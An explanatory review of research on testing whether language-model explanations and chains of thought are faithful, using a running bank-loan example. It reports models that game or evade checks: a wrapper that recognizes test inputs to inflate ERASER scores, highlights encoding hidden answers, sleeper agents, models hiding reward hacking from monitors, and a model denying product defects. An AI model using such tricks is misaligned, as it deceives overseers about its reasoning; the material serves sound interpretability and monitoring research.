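A clerk could predict every decision by the bank's model without knowing how the model works internally. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that every faithfulness test then in use had the same limit, because it examined only the model's inputs and outputs.

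Those tests change a model's input text and compare its outputs, while faithfulness concerns what happens inside the model. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, since contradictory outputs are a sign of trouble, but it isn't sufficient. A model might produce its answers with one set of parameters (the numbers set during training) and its explanations with another, having learned to make the two match. Parcalabescu and Frank also mention "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Such a model could pass any test that didn't include the trigger.

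The existing tests gave different results for the same models and data when compared on 11 open models and five tasks. Since nobody knew which explanations were faithful, the comparison couldn't show which test was right.

Siegel and colleagues reply that a shift in a model's probabilities reveals a real dependence on whatever changed, and more tests make this reply stronger. Suppose the bank changes only the postcode on 5,000 applications and 400 decisions flip, nearly all of them against postcodes on the same side of town. A process that ignored postcodes would not behave like that. Consistent behaviour across many such changes is evidence about the process, because each result rules out some processes that could have produced the decisions.

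Testing a model's outputs can't narrow the possible explanations of its reasoning to one. For example, one loan-approval model might calculate the monthly repayment and compare it with the applicant's spare income, while another might have memorized a table of incomes and loan sizes that leads to the same decisions. "The repayment would exceed your spare income" describes the first model's reasoning but not the second's, and no test on applications that the table covers could distinguish the two models. This limitation matters little for an explanation that only identifies what a decision depended on, but much more for one that describes intermediate steps.

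Looking inside the model also leaves some questions open. Parcalabescu and Frank admit it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, assumes that the input words that contribute most to an answer also contribute most to a faithful explanation of it. It estimates the contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A word's value is its average effect on the output's probability over all the orders in which the words could be added.

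Suppose an application contains only an income and a postcode.

| What the model sees | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.6 |
| Postcode only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the income raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if the postcode is already there, so its value is the average, 0.15. Adding the postcode raises the probability by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.3 if the income is already there, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the income's share of that rise is 37.5% and the postcode's is 62.5%.

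The program then calculates shares in the same way for each word of the explanation and averages them. If the income contributes 90% and the postcode 10% to "the income is too low", the explanation's shares differ markedly from the decision's, and the score falls. This method doesn't require anyone to insert a word or judge whether the explanation mentions it.

CC-SHAP relies on changed inputs, although it needs no specially written edits and Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as working without input edits. SHAP values are estimated by masking parts of the input and recording the effect on the output, just as the probabilities in the table come from hiding parts of the application. An application with no income on it may be as unusual an input for the model as one with a random adjective. CC-SHAP agreed most with the counterfactual test of inserted words, which makes sense if both measure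 reactions to changed inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency too, and only a small step towards measuring faithfulness.

Similar contributions also don't make an explanation true. If the model wrote "your postcode played no part in this decision", the postcode might contribute heavily to both the refusal and that statement. The two patterns would match, so the false explanation would score well. Bhan and colleagues object that such measures can show whether the same parts of a model produced the answer and the explanation, but not what the activity in those parts means.

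### Looking for a stated reason inside the model

Bhan and colleagues' method, NeuroFaith, tries to supply that meaning. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are its internal activity. Many researchers think that a concept such as "low income" corresponds to a particular pattern in the numbers. NeuroFaith has three steps:

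1. A second language model reads the explanation and lists the concepts that it gives as reasons.
2. The researchers choose the layers and token positions that matter most for the task. They then test each concept there, either by checking whether the activity contains it or by changing its pattern and measuring the effect on the answer.
3. The score is the share of the listed concepts that pass.

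If the bank's model listed the applicant's income and job as reasons for a refusal, researchers could weaken the pattern for low income and see whether a refusal became less likely, then do the same for the job. If only weakening the income pattern had an effect, the explanation would score 0.5.

The score covers only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so it can detect an invented reason but not an omitted one. "The income is too low" would get full marks if income had any effect in the right direction, even if the postcode had a far larger effect.

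Bhan and colleagues used the intervention for classification tasks, but for two-step reasoning questions they only checked whether a concept was present. One such question asks for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. A model can reach "Sweden" by first identifying Ingmar Bergman, and its explanation will normally name someone as the director. The researchers looked for that name in the model's internal activity with Patchscopes, a tool that inserts a piece of that activity into a new prompt and has a model put it into words. The table shows how often they found the name for questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

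| Model | Questions answered correctly | Named middle step found inside: correct answers | Named middle step found inside: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

The models got most questions wrong, so the figures for correct answers come from a small part of the data. An explanation can count as faithful here even if it names the wrong director, as long as the same wrong name appears in the model's internal activity.

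When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, its explanation named the right middle step 77.8% of the time, but Patchscopes found that step inside the model only 64.9% of the time. In at least 12.9% of those cases, the model named the right step without any detected trace of it. With *Persona*, for example, the model may have linked the film directly to Sweden and added Bergman to the explanation afterwards, or Patchscopes may have missed him. Patchscopes could also find Bergman when the answer didn't depend on him, since a model might activate "Bergman" whenever it reads the film's title, whatever the question is.

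In another example, a model answered correctly but named the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, while its internal activity indicated Noam Chomsky. When the researchers shifted the activity towards a pattern associated with faithful explanations, the model named Chomsky.

### Shared concepts and concepts that matter

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured presence and influence separately on the same questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a large dictionary of activity patterns and expresses a model's activity as a combination of a few of them. They treated each pattern as a concept.

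The model answers each question once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. For each run, the program lists the concepts that are active when the model gives its answer. Suppose the bank's model has five active concepts when it refuses a loan directly and six when it refuses after reasoning, and three of these are active in both runs. That makes eight different concepts in total, so the overlap is 3/8. This fraction is the Jaccard similarity, one of three measures of overlap in the study.

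To measure influence, the researchers subtract the shared concepts from the activity in the direct run, an operation known as ablation, and record the change in the answer's probability:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed).

The same overlap of 3/8 could come with a small or a large Δp. If the three shared concepts were "loan", "formal English" and "a question about money", removing them might lower the probability of refusal only from 0.90 to 0.88, a Δp of 0.02. If one of them were "poor neighbourhood" instead, the probability might fall to 0.30, a Δp of 0.60.

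Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, the overlap was fairly high but barely predicted influence. Cases with above-median overlap also had above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two measures were unrelated. The measures agreed somewhat better in the later layers of most models, and in some early layers the correlation was negative. A high overlap with a Δp near zero may indicate that the reasoning justifies the answer after the fact, using concepts that the direct answer also activates but doesn't need.

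Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that were active in only one of the runs had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't just caused by deleting concepts. Removing the most strongly active concepts in the direct run had only slightly more effect than removing the shared ones. The shared concepts may therefore matter because they are strongly active, not because the reasoning uses them. However, Wang and colleagues ran another control that matched the size of the deleted activity, and it also had almost no effect, which makes strength alone a less likely explanation.

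The score also depends on which layer the researchers measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. It usually peaked in the middle to late layers, perhaps because the last ones mostly prepare the output. The researchers suggest reporting either the peak or the average over all layers. The average seems safer for comparing models, since the highest of about thirty values will be inflated for a model whose results vary a lot between layers.

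None of these measures uses the text of the chain of thought. They compare the model's activity when it answers, so a chain that named the postcode and one that denied its influence could get the same Δp. Wang and colleagues examined the wording separately, in case studies, by matching concepts with short descriptions. On a logic question about Chinese folk art, the concepts in Gemma 2 9B included cultural heritage, which was the subject of the text, and exam-style writing translated from Chinese, which was not mentioned in the reasoning. Across the case studies, some of the concepts with a large effect on the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. Few people would mind if an explanation left out the exam style, but the bank's applicants would mind if it left out their postcode.

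### Making a model forget one step

Researchers can also change a model's parameters instead of removing activity while it runs. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that deleting a sentence from a chain of thought proves little, because the model can often supply the missing information from memory. They therefore try to remove the information from its parameters. Zaman and Srivastava later applied this forgetting test to chains that had failed a hint test.

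A program splits the model's chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, it uses negative preference optimization to train a fresh copy of the model to assign that sentence a lower probability. It trains only on content words, such as nouns and verbs, because earlier attempts had damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning. It also changes only one kind of component, which previous research had linked to storing facts. The altered model then answers the original question without writing any reasoning. If training against at least one sentence changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful.

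The researchers tried this on four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer clearly more often than inserting a mistake into the written chain did. The researchers suggest that tests that damage the text may underestimate faithfulness. They may be right, but a cruder intervention would change more answers too, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that unlearning is the better test.

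To check for side effects, they asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset. Between 95% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same on average, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

A chain passes if even one answer changes, so small side effects can accumulate. If forgetting an unrelated sentence changes 3% of answers, a chain of five sentences has a 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, chance of passing by accident. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the accidents are independent. Accidents at this rate would not explain most of the 71%, but they could explain a good part of the 22%.

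The other questions are also an easy check to pass, since most of them concern different facts. If the bank's model was trained to forget "the applicant's rent is high" and then approved the loan, the rent might have been the reason for the refusal, or the training might have weakened all of the model's knowledge of household budgets. To tell which, researchers could make the model forget a sentence about budgets that played no part in its reasoning.

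The more thoroughly a model unlearned its reasoning steps, the more often its answers changed, with a correlation of 0.94. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains of thought are generally faithful. But they note that stronger unlearning damages the model, and damage would produce the same correlation.

People weren't good at identifying the steps that the model's answer depended on. In a study of 100 examples, participants rated how well a step supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the drop in the answer's probability when the model was made to forget that step. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the answer more likely.

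### What these interventions assume

All the methods that alter a model depend on researchers being able to locate the concept they want to change. A dictionary of patterns might contain "poor neighbourhood" but nothing for the particular side of town that the bank's model is biased against. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study with a dictionary four times as large and with one that used fewer patterns at a time. The Δp values correlated at more than 0.8 with the originals, so the results don't depend much on the dictionary's settings. However, all the dictionaries could still miss the same concept.

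The intervention must also change only that concept. Neighbourhood and income are correlated in the text that models learn from, so the pattern for a poor neighbourhood may carry some information about income. Removing that pattern could make the postcode look responsible for an effect of low income. Changing one fact in a written application without altering the others is difficult for the same reason, but a person can check the edited application by reading it, which isn't possible with the numbers that make up the model's internal activity.

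Unlearning may also fail to remove the knowledge it targets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The study didn't cover the unlearning of reasoning steps. If the same thing happens there, a model's answer could change because training blocked one route to a fact, or stay the same because the model still reached the fact by another route.

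Finally, the altered model has to work normally in other respects. Subtracting several patterns at once may put it into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its answer might then change only because it is malfunctioning. Controls such as Wang and colleagues' random deletions reduce this worry but can't eliminate it, because deleting important activity may disrupt a model in ways that deleting unimportant activity doesn't.

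As with edits to the application, removing one of two sufficient reasons may leave the decision unchanged. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their score as a lower bound. An unchanged answer might mean that the reasoning was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another sufficient reason. But the score is a lower bound only if every changed answer results from removing the step, and some answers may change by accident.

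### Putting internal activity into words

The methods described so far need a list of concepts or sentences to test. Newer tools translate the model's internal activity directly into text, which can include reasons that nobody thought to look for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that reads out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each layer. The method can reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. In October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reported, as an early result, that an improved version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Bergman in a question about the film *Persona*.

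A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a single list of internal numbers and another copy to rebuild the list from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average list and 1 means a perfect copy. The descriptions must therefore contain a lot of information about the activity, but the training does not directly reward true statements.

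The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. Its couplets then tended to end in "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that influenced the output, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

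The tool has also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

But the descriptions contain false details. A description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but auditors want claims about what the model believes or intends, which are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim, that a model suspected it was being evaluated, by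 comparing how often it appeared in different kinds of conversation. It appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

In December 2026, Lindsey called it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy ways to inspect a model's activity directly, because written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. As one sign of this, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey added that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A description that may contain false details can suggest where to look, but it can't establish what the model was thinking. If it portrayed the bank's model as thinking about a rough part of town, the bank would have good reason to change the postcode and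 run the application again, but it would not yet have a finding to put in a letter to the applicant.

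## How can scores rise without better explanations?

Suppose a regulator required the bank's model to reach a certain faithfulness score. The bank could make the explanations more accurate, or it could raise the score some other way. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, the bank could copy the whole application into every explanation, which gives a perfect score on the original counterfactual test. Tests that examine the model more closely can fail too.

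### Removing the highlighted words

Researchers often test highlight explanations by removing words from the input and recording how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. ERASER, a widely used benchmark, has two scores of this kind:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(answer | highlighted words alone) − P(answer | whole text)

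Comprehensiveness is high if the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is high if its confidence holds when only those words are kept. The sufficiency formula comes from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which reverses ERASER's sign so that higher is better on both scores.

In one example, a model reads the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." and gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. Without the highlighted words, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1.

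If the model's confidence in its prediction is c when it reads the whole text, comprehensiveness can't exceed c and sufficiency can't exceed 1 − c, so their sum can't exceed 1.

Both scores depend on how the model responds to text with words missing, which doesn't resemble the reviews it normally classifies. Its confidence might drop because the missing words were important evidence or because the remaining text is garbled.

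### A wrapper that recognizes the test

Hsia and colleagues exploited this difference between test inputs and ordinary text. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was a whole review, the highlighted words alone or the words left over. In the last two cases, it also had to identify the answer that the highlights were meant to explain. They then put a wrapper around the original model:

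- If the detector reports a whole review, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's answer.
- If it reports highlighted words for "positive", the wrapper returns "positive" with a confidence of 1.
- If it reports the leftover words from a "positive" review, the wrapper gives "positive" a confidence of 0.

In the film example, the model still gives the whole review 0.7, but the leftover words now get 0 instead of 0.4. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest value possible at that level of confidence.

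The table shows results for a set of real film reviews. One method highlights words according to the model's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. Another, LIME, estimates each word's importance from how the model's output changes when the text is altered. The last picks words at random.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: with wrapper | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: with wrapper |
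|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The wrapper changed neither the highlights nor the predictions on whole reviews, yet random highlights with the wrapper scored far above LIME's highlights without it. Sufficiency rose less, partly because the original model's confidence already averaged 85.8% when it was given only the highlighted words.

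The trick worked with imperfect detectors, which classified about 85% to 94% of inputs correctly on the film reviews. On two of the four other datasets, the wrapped model did slightly worse at its ordinary task, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as test inputs.

### Hiding the answer in the highlights

Some systems first highlight parts of a text, then classify it using only those parts. If developers train the highlighter and classifier together, the highlighter can learn to encode the answer in its choice of highlights. For example, it could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The classifier would always recover the intended answer, but a reader could not tell from the punctuation why the review was classified that way.

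*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X to detect such codes. It trains a separate evaluator model to predict the correct labels from texts with random words hidden. The evaluator has never learned the private code, so a lone comma shouldn't help it. If the evaluator is much less accurate than the original system when given only the highlights, the highlights probably contain a code. Hsia and colleagues counted a 10% drop in accuracy as detection.

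Two methods beat the test. The first used word counts from the training data. After the model had classified a review, a program highlighted the words most typical of reviews with that label, using nothing from the model except its answer. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten highlighted words, just enough to avoid detection, and 92.4% accurate with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the original model.

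Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so they arguably deserved a high EVAL-X score as a justification of the label. But they were not evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the program would have chosen the same words for any model that gave that answer.

The second method is harder to defend. With access to the evaluator, a program can search the review for a single word that makes the evaluator agree with the original model, and highlight only that word. For cases without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. This also avoided detection, but only with 50 or more highlighted words.

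### What a deliberate exploit proves

A single wrapper proves that a high comprehensiveness score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of how a model handles ordinary text. The wrapped system does lose confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so the score is accurate in that narrow sense. But it doesn't show that the system relies on those words when given a whole review.

The exploit doesn't show how often ordinary development inflates the scores. Someone would have to build this wrapper deliberately, and comparing methods that weren't designed to exploit the test on an unmodified model may still be informative. The risk grows if developers train thousands of models and keep the ones with the highest scores, because some may respond to incomplete text in ways that happen to raise their scores.

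Hsia and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to train models on texts with random words missing. This would make a model's responses to such texts less erratic, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding a wrapper afterwards. Hsia and colleagues also cite Dylan Slack and colleagues, who used a wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and a similar method. A bank could use the same technique to keep the postcode out of its highlights, so an auditor would need access to the whole system, not just its scores.

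### What can change when developers train on a score

Training a model on an explanation score can raise the score without improving the explanations, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the bank's model often refuses applicants because of their postcodes but gives income as the reason, and the bank trains it until its explanation score rises. The bank could find out what changed by swapping postcodes on the same applications before and after training.

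| What changed | Effect of the postcode on decisions | Explanations that name the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation moved towards the behaviour | Same as before | More, but only where the postcode matters |
| The behaviour moved towards the explanation | Smaller | Same as before |
| Only the wording changed | Same as before | No more than before, or more whether or not the postcode matters |

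Applicants might well prefer the second outcome, but it wouldn't make the model better at reporting hidden influences, and neither would deleting the postcode from applications.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, call the first two outcomes self-description and self-alignment. They propose training models on how well several responses fit together, instead of judging each response alone. A consistency function gives a group of responses 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. If the bank's model states that postcodes make no difference, but its decision changes when the postcode is swapped, its responses score −1. Changing either the statement or the decision could raise the score to 0.

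Pres and colleagues expect well-behaved models to be easier to describe and models that describe themselves well to be easier to control, so progress on either should help with the other. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture in a position paper. They also cite a study in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to agree with users.

They acknowledge that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with useless behaviour. For example, the bank's model could refuse everyone, which would make its statement about postcodes true. It could also explain every decision as "weighing all the circumstances", which no later decision could contradict. They suggest combining consistency with training for helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Those safeguards would discourage blanket refusals, but the bank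 would still need the postcode swaps to find out whether the statement or the decisions had changed.

### Rewarding a judge's approval

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores responses roughly as a human judge would. The reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no record of how the language model reached its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how this affects explanations when an honest one would reveal that the language model had broken a rule.

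In the first task, Llama 3.1 8B had to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the second, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the job. To measure the influence of the forbidden information, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the job with a neutral word such as "person".

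In the first test, which involved no training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of this gain doesn't indicate greater reliance on the solution, since accuracy also rose when the solution was missing. The accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points.

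The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. Choosing the best of 16 responses widened the gap in stereotypical answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The model itself hadn't changed, so the reward model's preferences must have caused the shift.

The researchers then trained the model on the reward models' preferences. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and didn't acknowledge using it. These are the rates when they sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer:

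| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Larger reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Larger reward model, with added disclosures | 35.2% | 7.5% |

Training for approval made explanations less faithful in three of the four cases. The pronoun explanations improved with the smaller reward model, so the loss of faithfulness depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly.

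The last row shows an attempted fix. Whenever removing the forbidden information changed the answer, the researchers added an admission of its use to the response before the reward model scored it. This worked well for pronouns but not for mathematics. A stricter version, which added the admission only when the original answer was also correct or stereotypical, gave 32.5% and 11.7%.

The added sentence lowered the reward for using the information, whether or not the model admitted using it. For pronouns, training with this sentence brought the model's answers 7.8 points closer to those it gave without the job title than training on the unaided reward model did. At least part of the improvement therefore came from a change in behaviour. Acknowledgements also generally became more common, so the explanations probably changed too.

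### Rewarding mentions and rewarding predictions

A developer could instead reward the model for disclosing a cue that influenced its answer. In verbalization fine-tuning, a method by Miles Turpin and colleagues, another model rewrites reasoning that failed to disclose a planted cue, and the original model trains on the corrected text. This encourages disclosure, but does little to keep the model from also citing cues that had no effect.

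Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Their main experiments follow these steps:

1. The model answers a two-option question containing a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
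3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the original model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In one example, a woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for breakfast, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no before and after training, though it answered yes when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Before training, it called the act minor in its reasoning. After training, it called the act clearly inconsiderate, then said it would change its answer to match the user's view.

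The researchers measured how often the simulator detected a cue's influence (recall) and how often it correctly found no influence (specificity). Their main measure, the G-mean, is the square root of recall × specificity. A model wouldn't improve its score by blaming the cue every time, because recall would be 100% but specificity would be 0%, making the G-mean zero.

The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. In a direct comparison on general-knowledge questions, this method raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5.

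To find out whether the reasoning or the answers had changed, Hase and Potts ran a second simulator that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning. If the answers had become easier to predict, this simulator would have improved too. Its scores stayed stable on the questions with cues, so the gain came from the reasoning. This doesn't prove that the new reasoning accurately describes the computation, because the model might have learned to recognize when a cue would sway it and to add a suitable sentence.

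The control gave a different result for more varied questions, which a language model generated by changing details such as the entities involved. Accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets, the simulator without the reasoning improved too. There, the model's answers had become more predictable, but its explanations hadn't become more informative. The bank could see the same pattern if training made its decisions more uniform.

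The reward can also make a model more likely to follow cues. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to examples where the reasoning corrected the simulator's prediction. These were mostly cases where the cue had swayed the model, because the simulator rarely guessed this from the answer alone. Training on these examples encouraged the model both to disclose the cue and to follow it. With a weight of 5, large models followed cues about as often as before, but a higher weight could increase this. Their explanations would then score better partly because the models had more bias to disclose.

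The skill did transfer to new material. After training on general-knowledge questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved its G-mean from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions and from 0.55 to 0.90 on science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean reached 0.81 on kinds of cue it hadn't been trained on.

Those new cues still pointed towards an answer. For cues that pointed away from one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour. The model had trained on the same cues it was tested on and learned the training examples perfectly, so a lack of training doesn't explain the small gain. Hase and Potts suspect that it reflects language models' difficulty with negation. They also found no transfer between questions with cues and the more varied questions.

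### Rewarding information about the answer

In October 2026, Bakker and Anwar tested a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their method rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output beyond what the prompt provides, and it needs neither planted cues nor a judge.

For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for a chain is

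(1/L) × ln[P(answer | this chain) / average P(answer | each chain)],

where L is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose the bank's model writes two chains about the same application, and the first ends in a one-token answer, "refuse". The probability of "refuse" is 0.9 after the first chain and 0.3 after the second, so the average is 0.6 and the first chain earns ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If "refuse" had a probability of 0.9 after both chains, the reward would be zero. An honest account of a decision that never varies would therefore earn nothing, although longer answers leave more room for variation.

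An explanation can also be informative about the answer without being true. If the model always refused after writing an argument for approval, the argument would predict the answer perfectly while supporting the opposite one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring a model through its reasoning but doesn't guarantee success, because the monitor may fail to extract or use it. The October method discourages private codes by penalizing changes to which answers follow a given chain, and it concentrates on the least informative chains.

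Bakker and Anwar call an improvement "revelation" if the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, and "replacement" if both its reasoning and its behaviour change. One experiment used a model that had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and that concealed this in its reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After | Control rewarded for longer reasoning |
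|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that a monitor detected from the reasoning | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The control's reasoning was about as long as the trained model's, so length explains little of the increase in detection. The reward might also have encouraged the model to copy its final program into its reasoning, but removing such copies lowered detection only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

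To separate the two routes, the researchers gave the trained model's chains of thought to the old model and had it write the programs. Its programs passed all the tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the trained model and 12.0% for the old model with its own chains. This supports replacement, because the old model could already turn good reasoning into good programs, and training had mainly changed which reasoning the model produced first.

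Training probably also revealed some cheating that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Detected cheating rose from about 1.2% of all programs (86.3% × 1.4%) to 9.9% (26.6% × 37.4%), which wouldn't have happened if training had only removed hidden cheating.

The same calculation gives a different result in their second experiment, in which a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects. After training, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor's detection rate for the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. But detected denials made up about 22% of cases before training and 23% after. Most of the rise in the detection rate could therefore have come from the model making fewer hidden denials, not from it becoming more open about the rest. Comparing its reasoning before and after training, for the same customers and only where it denied the defect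 both times, would help show whether it became more open.

Several measures that played no part in training also improved. In the programming experiment, a model judge found that the share of chains that agreed with the resulting program rose from 6.8% to 78.6%. Cutting the reasoning short had about six times as much effect on the outcome as before. The second result is not fully independent of the training reward, which already favours chains that make their own answers more likely.

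The researchers also used requests for harmful help to train models that hadn't learned to hide anything. On SORRY-Bench, one set of these requests, the share of unsafe responses rose only from 21.9% to 22.8%. A monitor read partial reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 64.5% to 69.8%. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity improved from 68.5% to 73.6%, so the gain wasn't limited to the wording of the reasoning. The stable rate of unsafe responses makes a large change in behaviour less likely, but the model could have started refusing some requests it used to accept and accepting about as many that it used to refuse.

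## How can the measures themselves be tested?

Researchers need to test a faithfulness measure on explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, just as a bank can test a forgery check on genuine signatures and on ones its own staff have forged. Researchers have to create these explanations because nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

### Random highlights

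*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with a one-line film review in which four methods had highlighted words. One measure ranked LIME's highlights the best of the four, and another ranked them the worst.

To choose between measures, the researchers defined diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

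D(F) = P(u ≻F v | u ≻ v)

Here u and v are two explanations of the same answer, u ≻ v means that u is more faithful, and u ≻F v means that the measure F gives u the better score. The estimate of diagnosticity is the fraction of pairs with a known order that F ranks correctly. A measure that scores the more faithful explanation higher in 80 of 100 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.8, and one that assigns random scores has about 0.5.

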